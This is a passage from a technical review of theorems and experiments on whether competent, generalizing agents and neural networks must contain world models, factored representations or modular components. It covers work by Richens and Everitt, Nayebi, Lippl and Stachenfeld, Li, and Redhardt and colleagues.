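However, these agents had a built-in explicit world model and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a world model from behavior. It isn't evidence that agents trained without a world model develop one.

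### Information in a policy and components of a network

The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy determines the transition function, to within the stated error. *General agents contain world models* explicitly draws no conclusion about how the agent uses this information, such as whether it plans with it. The theorem couldn't support one, because its premise and result concern only the policy.

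The extraction procedure would recover the same world model whether it was applied to an agent that calculates its bets from each button's stored reliability or to a table of that agent's answers. As with the adder and the table, only the calculating agent has a world-model component that an engineer can edit. If further wear lowers button 2's success rate from 70% to 50%, the table of answers needs at least four corrections for the 20-try bets alone, because the right choice changes at *k* = 10, 11, 12 and 13.

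The theorem implies even less about goals, because the experimenter supplies the goal as an input. The paper describes three related problems: planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model, and the extraction procedure derives the world model from a policy and a goal. Starting with a known goal lets the procedure avoid the ambiguity between planners and rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann found, but it also means the result can't show that the agent stores its goal in a separate component. Nor does the result cover an agent whose goal comes from training instead of instructions, the case Carlsmith's "goal slot" describes.

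The theorem also does not depend on whether the goals are new to the agent. The paper presents its result as one about agents that generalize, but the formal assumption is only that the agent does well. An agent that had practiced every test goal would also satisfy it. Success on held-out goals matters here as evidence that the agent is broadly competent, which is hard to establish from a few ordinary tasks. For instance, some navigation models usually give good routes even though the map their routes imply is incoherent.

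The paper concludes that there is "no model-free path to general agents". "Model-free" usually describes agents that learn what to do without learning a separate model of what will happen. The conclusion is right in the sense that a general agent of this kind must still acquire the information such a model would contain, wherever it keeps it. The paper also argues that this is a reason to build agents with explicit world models, which may make them easier to inspect and help them learn faster.

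### Randomized agents, hidden states and single goals

The original theorem excludes agents that act at random. An agent that flips a coin to choose between the two options of a bet succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, even though its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, therefore assumes a failure rate below one half, so that the experimenter can look for the point where the agent starts to favor the other option. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for agents that don't randomize. For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 without randomization.

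Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. Written out in full, the bet about 20 tries lists all of the more than a million possible orders of successes and failures. A bet can instead offer one run of successes or one run of failures, as in the experiment with 20 states. Suppose an agent prefers three successes in a row to one failure, but prefers one failure to four successes in a row. If it is choosing optimally, *P* must be between about 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't randomize, the error from such bets shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound.

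Cifuentes also shows that the recovery works when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After its first action, it can do no better than move at random, which will eventually produce all the required tries, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Only the first action depends on what the agent knows, because it has to know *P* to choose the better option. He adds that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

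Nayebi (2026) takes that approach in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. Simple yes-or-no bets reveal only which outcome is more likely. For example, the agent should bet the same way on a hidden coin that lands heads 60% of the time as on one that lands heads 90% of the time. An experimenter can recover the probability itself by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds.

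Nayebi also relaxes the assumption that the agent is competent at every goal, and requires only a low average failure rate. This is closer to how the agents in the 20-state experiment behaved. But part of his error bound is proportional to that rate and doesn't shrink as the goals get longer.

All of these results assume that the agent can handle many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the composite goals unnatural and ask how much we can learn from an agent that does one thing perfectly. Their environment has *n* states (*n* is not the depth of a goal here) and *m* actions. The agent maximizes a single reward, and its policy lists the action to take in each state. If we initially know nothing about the transition probabilities, learning the optimal policy gives us exactly *n* log *m* bits of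 information about them.

The proof relies on symmetry. There are *mⁿ* possible policies. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of its action and a second policy's action in every state where they differ gives an environment in which the second policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of *mⁿ*.

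An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The optimal policy for one reward provides about 46 bits of information about all of them together, which is also the number of bits needed to write the policy down. A table listing one action for each state therefore carries as much information about the environment as the theorem requires, though it would not normally be called a model. Harwood and his coauthors say they make no claims about the form an internal world model must take.

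### "Informational modularity"

Nayebi's paper comes closest to a theorem about modules. One corollary derives "informational modularity" for agents that face several kinds of test, which sounds like the conclusion people want to draw from success on the goal–environment grid.

The corollary assumes that everything the agent retains from its past is in a single memory state *M*. If two histories produce the same *M*, the agent can't tell them apart and will bet the same way after both. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but some event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent that confuses them will bet badly after at least one. A low failure rate therefore limits how often the agent can confuse histories that call for different bets.

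The corollary then divides the tests into blocks that don't overlap. A test comes from block *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and each block includes tests that can expose confused histories. Let *qᵢ* be the probability that the agent's memory confuses a randomly chosen pair of histories and that a random test from block *i* exposes the confusion. If δ̄ is the agent's average failure rate over such pairs, then for every block

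*qᵢ* ≤ 2δ̄ / (*pᵢ* *c*(γ)), where *c*(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For example, if γ = 0.25, δ̄ = 0.01 and there are two equally common blocks, then *qᵢ* is at most 6% for each. For a block that makes up only a tenth of the tests, the limit is 30%, so at the same failure rate an agent can forget more of what it rarely needs. As the failure rate approaches zero, exposed confusions disappear from every block.

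This means that a competent agent remembers enough for each kind of test, but not that it keeps what it needs for different tests in different parts. Suppose an agent briefly sees the dial's shift label and which of five drawers holds a key. One block of tests is about the dial, and the other is about the drawers. One agent could store the shift in one register and the drawer in another. Another could number the 25 possible situations in a scrambled order, store only the current situation's number, and look up its bets in a table. Neither agent ever confuses two situations, so both satisfy the corollary perfectly. But the second agent has no separate part for the shift that an experimenter could change without affecting its record of the drawer.

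The proof doesn't connect blocks with parts either. It applies the argument about confused histories once to each block, using the same *M*, and then adjusts for how common the block is. The blocks don't have to require different information. If the tests in both blocks depended only on the shift, an agent that remembered only the shift would satisfy the corollary.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, then their memories are the same up to an invertible recoding, meaning that we can translate each state of one memory into a state of the other and back again. The two registers and the scrambled number are recodings of each other, so they count as equivalent under the theorem, though only the registers are modular. Nayebi nevertheless lists "modular specialization" among the features that should emerge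 as AI systems become more capable. If that means specialized parts, the corollary doesn't support it.

### New goals and new environments

The extraction theorems deal with one environment at a time, or a single column of the goal–environment grid. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the four researchers behind the 2025 theorem, showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, which includes information about which things cause which.

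*General agents contain world models* argues that coping with changes to an environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in it. Suppose a heater and a warning lamp always go on and off together. An agent that knows what each button does to the pair can reach any achievable goal in that environment without knowing whether the heater powers the lamp or current reaches the heater through the lamp. But if someone removes the lamp, the heater will still work in the first case and not in the second. An agent that can cope with this change in either case has to know how the two are connected, which the original transition probabilities don't determine.

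The difference concerns variables that change at the same moment. The transition function contains some causal information, since it records what each action brings about, but the two directions of the grid provide different evidence. The policy of an agent that can reach many goals in one environment must encode what actions do there, and if the agent can also adapt when the workings of the environment change, its policy must encode more about why actions have those effects.

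Sometimes an agent has to infer which environment it is in. Nayebi proves that if two environments can produce the same latest observation but call for opposite bets on the same test, a competent agent's memory must distinguish them. As with the blocks of tests, this result shows what the memory must distinguish but not how it is organized.

The held-out pairings on the diagonal combine goals and environments that the agent has already met in training. If an agent with multistep goals succeeds on both these pairings and the ones it practiced, it is competent in every column. The extraction theorem then applies to each column separately and yields five transition functions, one for each shift. The theorem doesn't determine whether the network stores what these functions have in common once or five times.

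## Theorems on what generalizing to new combinations requires of representations

The extraction theorems assume an agent is competent, however it became so. Other theorems are about learning, and relate a network's success on combinations it wasn't trained on to the form of its internal representations. Some assume a form and derive which new combinations the network can handle, while others assume success and derive what form the representations must have.

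### Networks that can only add

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied kernel models, which turn each input into a fixed set of features and learn only how much weight to give each feature. A kernel model's output for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training input. Neural networks behave roughly like kernel models when their layers are very wide or their initial weights are large, because training then hardly changes the hidden layers.

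The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. On a goal–environment grid, two pairings in the same row share a goal, two in the same column share an environment, and any other two share nothing. Let *k*₁ be the similarity of pairings that share one component, and *k*₀ the similarity of pairings that share none. Training assigns a coefficient to each training pairing. A held-out pairing shares at most one component with any of them, so the model's score for it is

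*f*(*g*, *r*) = *k*₀*A* + (*k*₁ − *k*₀)(*A_g* + *B_r*),

where *A* is the sum of all the coefficients, *A_g* is the sum for training pairings with goal *g*, and *B_r* is the sum for those with environment *r*. The score is therefore a constant, plus one number for the goal, plus one number for the environment. No term depends on the two together.

Suppose a model has learned these scores:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
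|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Goal 2 | 4 | held out |

Moving from environment 1 to environment 2 adds 3 under goal 1. If the model puts no weight on features that respond to only one pairing of goal and environment, it also adds 3 under goal 2 and predicts 7. This prediction is correct whenever the effects of goal and environment are additive.

The effects of the goal and the shift don't add up on the dial, even with only two positions. The right button is then (*g* + *r*) mod 2. Suppose button 1 has a score of +1 and button 0 a score of −1. The right button is 0 when the goal and shift are both 0, and 1 when only one of them is 0. From these three cases, the additive model predicts a score of 1 + 1 − (−1) = +3 for goal 1 with shift 1, which strongly favors button 1, but the right button is 0, with a score of −1.

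An additive model does even worse on the five-position dial. Suppose we train it on the 20 pairings off the diagonal to score each button 1 if correct and 0 if not. For goal 2 with shift 2, the right button is 4. But button 4 is never correct elsewhere in that row or column, while each of the other buttons is correct once in both. The model therefore gives button 4 the lowest score. If it puts very little weight on individual pairings, it scores button 4 at about −1/3 and each of the other buttons at about +1/3. The same happens across the diagonal, so the model gets none of the five right, whereas random guessing would get one right on average.

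The strength of the behavioral evidence therefore depends on whether the goal and the environment interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the other. In an additive task, a network can pass the held-out test with a random hidden layer in which every unit mixes the goal with the environment, so passing is no evidence that training has built a component for either. On the dial, an agent that passes must have learned features suited to the task, as the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained did when they arranged numbers around circles. But passing still doesn't show that the agent represents the goal separately, because the arrow network passes without doing so.

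Most real goals and environments interact. For example, whether to turn left depends on both what you are looking for and where you are. But a kernel model can handle some interactions when inputs have more than two components, because it can also learn a value for any combination of components that appeared together in training. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, an input has two features and a context, and the context determines which feature matters. The model can learn a value for each context-feature pair and add these values up. It can then handle new pairings of the two features if each feature has already appeared in each context.

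The same could happen with an agent. Suppose its goal interacts with only one aspect of a building, whether the front door is locked, and the agent has pursued that goal with both locked and unlocked doors. A building with a locked door and unfamiliar wallpaper is a new environment, but the agent doesn't need to learn any new interaction to succeed there.

It isn't always obvious which tasks are additive. After learning that A ranks above B and B above C, a kernel model can infer that A ranks above C by giving each item a number and subtracting. But Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that it can't infer that A is equivalent to C after learning that A is equivalent to B and B to C. Whether two items are equivalent depends on the pair, so adding a separate value for each item can't determine it.

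### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

A kernel model can also get additive tasks wrong. Gradient descent fits the training data using the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to divide the output among all the useful features. If some features respond only to a particular pairing, they contribute part of the output for that pairing, and that part is missing for a new pairing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. If the model has one equally strong feature for each goal, each environment and each pairing in the table above, its prediction for the held-out pairing drops from 7 to about 3.3.

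They derive the size of the leak for a family of addition tasks. Each input consists of two symbols that stand for numbers, and the model has to learn the sum. The training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a chosen set of *p* symbols. If the numbers average zero, both overall and within the chosen set, the model's answer to a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

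where *S* measures how strongly the features represent single symbols. When *S* is ½, no feature responds to particular pairs, and *m* is 1. With *S* = 0.4 and *p* = 1, *m* is 2/3, so the model answers 4 when the true sum is 6. With *p* = 3, *m* rises to about 0.86. It makes no difference whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range of the chosen set.

Deep networks show a similar leak. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to add numbers assigned to pairs of handwritten digits. On new pairs, the networks' answers were too close to zero but still roughly proportional to the true sums. The leak was larger when the digits were closer together in the image, where the networks' internal features mixed them more.

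A network can therefore partly apply a general rule and partly memorize its training examples. An experimenter who sees only which action an agent chooses may miss the memorization, because shrinking all the action scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest. An agent can thus choose correctly on every held-out pairing even if its network has memorized a good deal.

Shortcut bias is a different problem. In the task where the context determines which feature matters, each feature points to category 1 or category 2. The hardest version leaves out of training every input whose first feature points to category 2 and whose second points to category 1. The context alone then predicts the right category for two-thirds of the remaining inputs. A model that relies on this shortcut and memorizes the exceptions fits the training data perfectly but gets every held-out input wrong, because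 the shortcut fails on all of them.

The kernel models got either all or none of the held-out inputs right, depending on details such as their depth. The deep networks did worse than chance on the hardest version of the task and better than chance on two easier versions that held out fewer inputs. The same kind of network can succeed or fail depending on which combinations are held out of training, so failure is weak evidence about its internal organization.

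Lippl and Stachenfeld also found that they could predict the deep networks' responses well by adding up values for familiar components and combinations. But they tested this on tasks that can be solved that way, and the theorem doesn't cover networks that learn new features.

### When a code must be additive

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, assume that a model generalizes to new combinations and derive what its representations must be like. They consider an encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each concept, such as shape or color, a separate linear readout uses weighted sums of those numbers to choose a value, such as "square" or "red". The encoder stays fixed while the readouts train on some combinations of concept values.

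They require three things of such a system:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, the readouts assign that combination to at least one point in the embedding space.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts classify every combination correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

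Their main proposition concerns *k* concepts with two values each. The permitted training sets can be either all sets of 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total, or sets of *k* + 1 combinations, with one starting combination and *k* others that each differ from it in one concept. With two concepts, both rules allow any three of the four cells in a 2×2 grid.

If gradient descent trains the readouts with a standard classification loss and all three requirements hold, each embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept. Changing one concept must also move the embedding at right angles to the way changing another concept moves it. In the 2×2 grid, the four embeddings must therefore form a rectangle.

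To see why, let the two concepts be a goal and an environment. Gradient descent with this loss approaches the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two goals. With three training cells, one goal appears only once, so its embedding must lie on the edge of the margin. Each of the four embeddings is the only one for its goal when the other cell with that goal is missing. Stability keeps the boundary in the same place whichever cell is missing, so all four embeddings lie on the margin's edges, two on each side.

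The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must connect embeddings that differ only in the goal. Changing the goal therefore moves the embedding by the same vector in both environments. Changing the environment moves it along the edge of the margin, at right angles to that vector. They also prove that, for two-valued concepts, a code of this form is enough for the three requirements to hold.

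This result is about internal structure, but the structure is a factored representation, not a set of modules. An engineer could change the goal readout's output by moving the embedding along the goal direction, without affecting the environment readout. But the computation that combines the goal with the environment to choose an action could still be a lookup table.

An agent can also choose the right action without meeting the theorem's requirements. The arrow network does so, although no readout of its summed state could identify the goal.

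Much of the result rests on stability. Suppose an encoder places the four combinations at these points:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Goal 2 | (1, 0) | (1.2, 1) |

Widest-margin readouts trained on any three of these points classify the fourth correctly, so the code meets the first two requirements. But the code isn't additive, since changing the goal moves the embedding by 1 in environment 1 and by 1.2 in environment 2. It fails only the stability requirement, because the boundary between the goals shifts with the point left out of training. The boundary crosses the horizontal axis at 0.5 when the missing point is (1.2, 1), and at 0.6 when it is (1, 0).

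Uselis and colleagues give more extreme examples in which readouts classify every combination perfectly although the code is far from additive. They describe stability as an idealization that may hold only approximately in practice. A typical held-out test doesn't check for stability, because the experimenter trains on one set of combinations and tests on the rest, so even a perfect score doesn't show what would have happened with a different training set.

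A weaker result holds without assuming stability. If linear readouts can identify the values of *k* concepts in every combination, the embedding must have at least *k* dimensions. For example, three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few.

Uselis and colleagues also examined existing image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text, while DINO learns from images alone. The test images varied in known ways, and one dataset showed simple figures that differed in shape, color, size, orientation and position. The researchers estimated a vector for each value, such as "red", by averaging the embeddings of all images that had it. They then checked how well sums of these vectors reproduced the embeddings, looking only at the directions that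 the readouts used.

The sums explained about 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions of change for different concepts were also close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12 (0 is a right angle), compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. When the researchers trained readouts on 10% of the combinations, encoders with more additive codes tended to do better on unseen ones.

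These results fit the theory's prediction but don't show that additive codes caused the better performance, since the encoders also differed in size, training data and training method. About half the variation was not additive, so these encoders fall well short of the structure that the theorem requires for perfect and stable generalization.

### When a network's structure must match the task

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) contains the theorem that appears to most directly support inferring modularity from generalization. Li describes a network as a computational graph, in which components pass values to one another. According to the theorem, a network provably generalizes to new combinations if and only if its graph matches the task's compositional structure and each component encodes just enough information.

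Li's main example has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The correct output is the XOR of the third input with the XOR of the first two. The training data includes all eight possible combinations except 100 and 110. One component of Li's network computes a hidden value from the first two inputs, and another combines this value with the third input.

The hidden value has to discard some information. If it records both of the first two inputs, then on 100 the second component receives "1 and 0" with a third input of 0, a combination that never occurred in training. If it records only whether the first two inputs differ, the second component receives exactly what it received on 010, which was in the training data. But if the hidden value discards even this, the second component may not be able to compute the answer.

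Li added noise to the hidden values and penalized large ones to encourage the network to discard unnecessary information. Over 25 runs, this network always got both held-out inputs right. A fully connected network learned the training data perfectly but always got both held-out inputs wrong. A network with the right division into components but without the noise and penalty did the same, so the built-in structure wasn't enough by itself.

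How the theorem bears on the inference depends on what "match" means. Li compares the network's graph with a reference graph, which must give the right answer for every input. Its components must also receive in testing only inputs they received in training. A task can have more than one such graph. In the XOR example, a graph that instead combines the second and third inputs, and then combines the result with the first input, also meets these conditions.

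Suppose the first two inputs describe the environment and the third is the goal. Li's original graph has a component that deals only with the environment, which looks a little like a world model. The alternative graph first combines the goal with part of the environment, and has no component that deals only with the environment. Both graphs match the task in Li's sense, so a match doesn't imply that the network separates its goal from its knowledge of the environment.

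The proof that a match is necessary uses an even weaker sense of "match". It assumes that if a network provably generalizes, its components received all their test inputs during training, or the network satisfies some equivalent condition. Since the network also gives the right answers, its own graph qualifies as a reference graph, and the match is between the network and itself. Li has verified the theorem in Lean, a program for checking proofs, but the theorem doesn't show that the network must have the structure a designer would have chosen for the task.

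Because the theorem is about provable generalization, success on held-out pairings doesn't establish that a network meets the theorem's condition. Li argues that training data alone can't rule out a solution that fits the data but fails on new combinations, so a guarantee needs some further constraint. But a network can succeed without a guarantee, as in Li's example of one that happens to start with the right weights.

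Even the adder from the dial example doesn't meet the condition if we treat addition as a single component. That component never receives goal 3 with shift 3 in training, so its training data doesn't determine its output for that pair. An adder built from smaller components, such as ones that handle one digit at a time, might avoid the problem. Otherwise, keeping the goal and the shift in separate components only moves the unfamiliar combination from the agent's input to the adder's input.

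Separate components help more when environments have something in common. Suppose a red label and a blue label both mean shift 4, and the agent has been trained on goal 3 with the red label but not the blue one. A component that translates both labels into "shift 4" and discards the color makes goal 3 with the blue label identical to the case the agent was trained on.

A monolithic network could also satisfy Li's condition, because Li counts any fixed function from some of the network's values to another as a component, whether or not a designer planned it. In the XOR example, some hidden units in a fully connected network could learn to ignore the third input and serve as Li's first component. The fully connected networks in the experiment didn't learn this, but the definition allows it. The definition doesn't require functional modularity either.

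### When single neurons specialize

Another theorem gives conditions under which individual neurons specialize, but generalization isn't one of them. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose neurons can't have negative activity and which use as little energy as possible. They derived exactly when each neuron represents a single variable in the most efficient linear network that has to reproduce its inputs. Roughly, this happens when the variables' values are spread widely enough across their possible combinations.

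A simple example shows how limiting energy use can favor either kind of code. Suppose two variables, *x* and *y*, each range from −1 to 1 and average 0. If one neuron represents *x* and another represents *y*, each needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity from going negative. If energy is measured as squared activity, the two constants add 2 units. A mixed code could use one neuron for (*x* + *y*)/√2 and another for (*x* − *y*)/√2. The varying part of the activity uses the same energy in both codes, so any difference in energy comes from the constants.

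If both variables can take extreme values in every combination, each mixed neuron can fall to −√2. The constants then add 4 units to the penalty, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. But if at most one variable is nonzero at a time, the mixed neurons never fall below −1/√2 and their constants add only 1 unit. This gives mixed neurons the lower penalty, though both codes carry the same information.

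Dorrell and colleagues applied this idea to recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. In some experiments, neurons there mixed information about space and reward, while in others, separate neurons carried each. They argue that this apparent conflict can be explained by whether space and reward varied over their ranges independently of each other. If so, changing where rewards appear could change whether neurons specialize, even if the animal's ability to handle new combinations stayed the same.

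## Experiments with networks that have no built-in modules

Early tests suggested that networks without built-in modules were bad at new combinations. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. All the networks they tried generalized poorly, as *Compositional Program Generation for Few-Shot Systematic Generalization* (2023) recounts, and follow-up work strengthened the finding. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* later looked for hidden subnetworks in networks trained on SCAN and concluded that the networks' solutions weren't compositional.

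In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reported that a standard transformer could generalize to new combinations. They changed the training instead of building in modules. They trained the network on many small invented languages, and in each one it had to infer the meaning of new commands from a few examples. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly.

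In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2020), Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent to move around a simulated room and follow commands made of a verb and an object. The agent could carry out commands whose verb and object it had encountered only separately. It did better when training included more words and objects, and when its view moved with it.

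In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) asked whether a plain network needs anything beyond more training tasks and more neurons to generalize to new combinations. They also looked at what the network's hidden layers encode when it succeeds.

### Tasks made from a pool of parts

Each of their tasks combines up to *K* parts from a pool of *M*. They call the parts modules, but these are ingredients of the task, not parts of the network that learns it, so "task modules" is a safer name. In the main family of tasks, each task module is a matrix of numbers. To make a task, the researchers choose some of the matrices, give each a strength between 0.5 and 1, and add them up. The sum provides the first layer of weights in a small network, called the teacher, with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs:

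*y* = Ω ReLU((*z*₁Θ₁ + … + *z_M*Θ*_M*)*x*),

where *x* is the input, Θ*ₘ* is a task module, *zₘ* is its strength (0 if the task doesn't use it), and Ω is a final layer that all tasks share. The learning network has to reproduce *y* when given *x* and a description of the task.

The task modules' combined effect on the output isn't the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one task module contributes −2 to a hidden unit and another contributes 3. Alone, they produce activities of 0 and 3, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Together they produce an activity of 1, but their separate activities sum to 3. A network that learned a separate output for each task module and added the outputs would get this wrong.

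The learning network was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers. It usually had four hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and it received the task description and the data side by side as one input. Nothing in its design separated one task module from another, or the task from the data.

The number of possible tasks grows quickly. Ignoring the strengths, there are 560 ways to choose 3 task modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32. Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks in most experiments, and up to 99.9% in one. They scored the network on the held-out tasks by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time.

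Performance on new combinations improved when fewer tasks were held out of training. It also improved with a larger pool of task modules or more modules per task, because both enlarge the family of possible tasks, and the same percentage of a larger family contains more training tasks. The number of training tasks needed to reach an *R*² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the family. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons, and the same trend appeared with a harder teacher that had three hidden layers.

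Larger networks also generalized better when trained on enough tasks. This is a little surprising, since a larger network has more room to memorize each training task separately. Redhardt and colleagues take the result as evidence that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions.

### A compact solution exists

They also prove that a multilayer perceptron can perform every task in such a family without becoming enormous. For a maximum error of ε, it needs a number of neurons that grows no faster than

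1/√ε + *M*.

For a fixed error, the network therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of task modules, not the number of combinations.

The proof builds the network in three steps. The first layer adds up the chosen matrices to get the weights the teacher would use. The next layers multiply these weights by the data. The last layers add up the products and apply the shared final layer Ω.

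Multiplying is the hard part, because a ReLU network can only draw functions made of straight segments. The proof gets around this with the identity

*ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²)/4,

which turns multiplication into squaring. A network can approximate the curve *a*² by a chain of straight segments. With 10 segments between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.0025, and with 20 it is a quarter of that. This is why the number of neurons depends on 1/√ε.

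The network in the proof is modular in a useful sense, although it is an ordinary multilayer perceptron. If the task description has one input for each task module, all of the network's information about task module 3 is in the weights leading out of input 3. By changing those weights, an engineer could correct the network's version of task module 3 in every combination that uses it.

But the theorem shows only that this network exists. Redhardt and colleagues say it is an open problem when gradient descent is guaranteed to find such a solution, and a trained network could generalize in some other way. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* proves that non-modular linear networks do not find the fully systematic solution to the tasks it studies, but Redhardt and colleagues' theorem depends on nonlinear units, which those networks lack.

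### Combined rewards in a grid world

Redhardt and colleagues repeated the experiments in a grid world taken from *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (2023), by Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues. An agent walks around the grid and collects colored objects. Each task module is now a preference, which assigns a reward to every color. The rewards in a task are the sum of several preferences, and the network has to choose the best action given those rewards and the positions of the agent and the objects. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to an agent pursuing goals in an environment.

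When two preferences are combined, the value of an action is not the sum of its values under each preference, even though the rewards are summed. Suppose the agent can go left, to a room with a red object and a blue object, and take only one of them, or go right, to a room with a green object. Preference A gives a reward of 3 for red and 2 for green, and preference B gives 3 for blue and 2 for green.

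| | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Preference A alone | 3 | 2 |
| Preference B alone | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 6 | 4 |
| A and B together | 3 | 4 |

Going left is best under either preference alone, but going right is best when both apply, because the agent can't take both the red object and the blue one. A network that learned how good each action is under each preference and added up the results would go left. To choose correctly in cases like this, a network has to combine the rewards before comparing routes, or do something equivalent.

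A plain network with two hidden layers did well on held-out combinations of preferences. With a pool of 16 preferences and up to 3 per task, it chose the best action 92% of the time. That average may include many easy decisions where adding up the values would also have worked. As in the main family, accuracy rose with more training tasks and larger networks. The researchers tried pools of up to 32 preferences and held out up to 98% of the tasks.

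They also varied how they described the task to the network. It did equally well when they listed the preferences directly, passed the list through a fixed rotation, or named the preferences in a sentence. Accuracy fell to 82% when they scrambled the list with a random, reversible neural network, and to 84% when they divided the range of possible strengths into intervals and shuffled the intervals. Both methods preserve all the information but make it harder to read.

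The held-out cases here are new goals made of familiar preferences. The layout of the objects varies, but the rules of the environment never change, so the experiment doesn't hold out pairings of a goal with an environment. Schug and colleagues also designed a grid world that comes closer to the goal–environment grid, but Redhardt and colleagues did not use it. Each task in that world specifies a maze, an object, an action to perform on the object and a quadrant of the map, so a held-out task can combine a familiar maze with a familiar object for the first time.

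Schug and colleagues had earlier found that modular networks beat monolithic ones in the grid world with preferences. But their networks had to infer the preferences from an agent's optimal behavior, and the monolithic designs could adapt to a new task only in limited ways, for instance by changing the last layer. So the earlier result may reflect how hard it is to infer a task rather than to combine familiar parts. In the main family, Redhardt and colleagues also described each task only by examples of inputs and correct outputs, and a plain network still generalized, with an *R*² of 0.97. They couldn't do this in the grid world because the input would have been too large.

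### Which combinations the network has to see

More training tasks don't help if they are the wrong ones. One condition, which Redhardt and colleagues call compositional support, is that every task module must appear somewhere in training. A network can't be expected to act on a preference that was absent from its training tasks.

The other condition is connected support, which Schug and colleagues illustrate with six task modules. In their example, the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. These tasks cover every module but never combine one from the first three with one from the last three, and the network can then fail on 1 with 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 links the two groups and removes the problem.

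A smaller example shows why the link matters. Suppose the teacher has two hidden units with ReLU activations, and its output is the sum of their activities. Task module A contributes 2 to the first unit and −1 to the second, while B contributes −1 and 3. Together they give 1 and 2, so the output is 3. If we swap B's two numbers, B alone still gives an output of 3, because ReLU turns −1 into 0. But A and B together now give 5 and −2, so the output is 5. If training never combines A and B, both versions of B fit the data equally well. The same is true of two groups of task modules that training never combines with each other, if we swap the numbers for every module in one group.

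Redhardt and colleagues show that this argument applies to any learner, including one without built-in modules. Their plain networks generalized worse when either condition was violated, in both the main family and the grid world. Schug and colleagues also found that their own networks generalized worse after disconnected training, even with about the same number of training combinations.

On a goal–environment grid, training would be disconnected if goals 1 and 2 appeared only in environments 1 and 2, and goals 3 and 4 only in environments 3 and 4. The dial agent's training is very well connected because each goal appears with four of the five shifts.

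Generalization also depends on how often each task module appears in training. Networks still generalized when every training task included at least one of a few popular task modules, but they did noticeably worse when some task modules appeared in only one training task each. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorize a rare task module's few appearances. By the same reasoning, an agent that has pursued only one goal in an environment would probably learn little about it that helps with other goals.

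### What the hidden layers encode

To see what a trained network encodes, Redhardt and colleagues fitted a linear decoder, which estimates the strength of each task module as a weighted sum of hidden activities. They fitted it on training tasks and tested it on held-out ones. They also tried to recover the same information from the task description. The table gives the results for a pool of 16 task modules with up to 3 per task. Figures are *R*² except in the last column, which gives accuracies.

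| Task description | Main family: from description | Main family: from hidden layer | Main family: new tasks | Grid world: from description | Grid world: from hidden layer | Grid world: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
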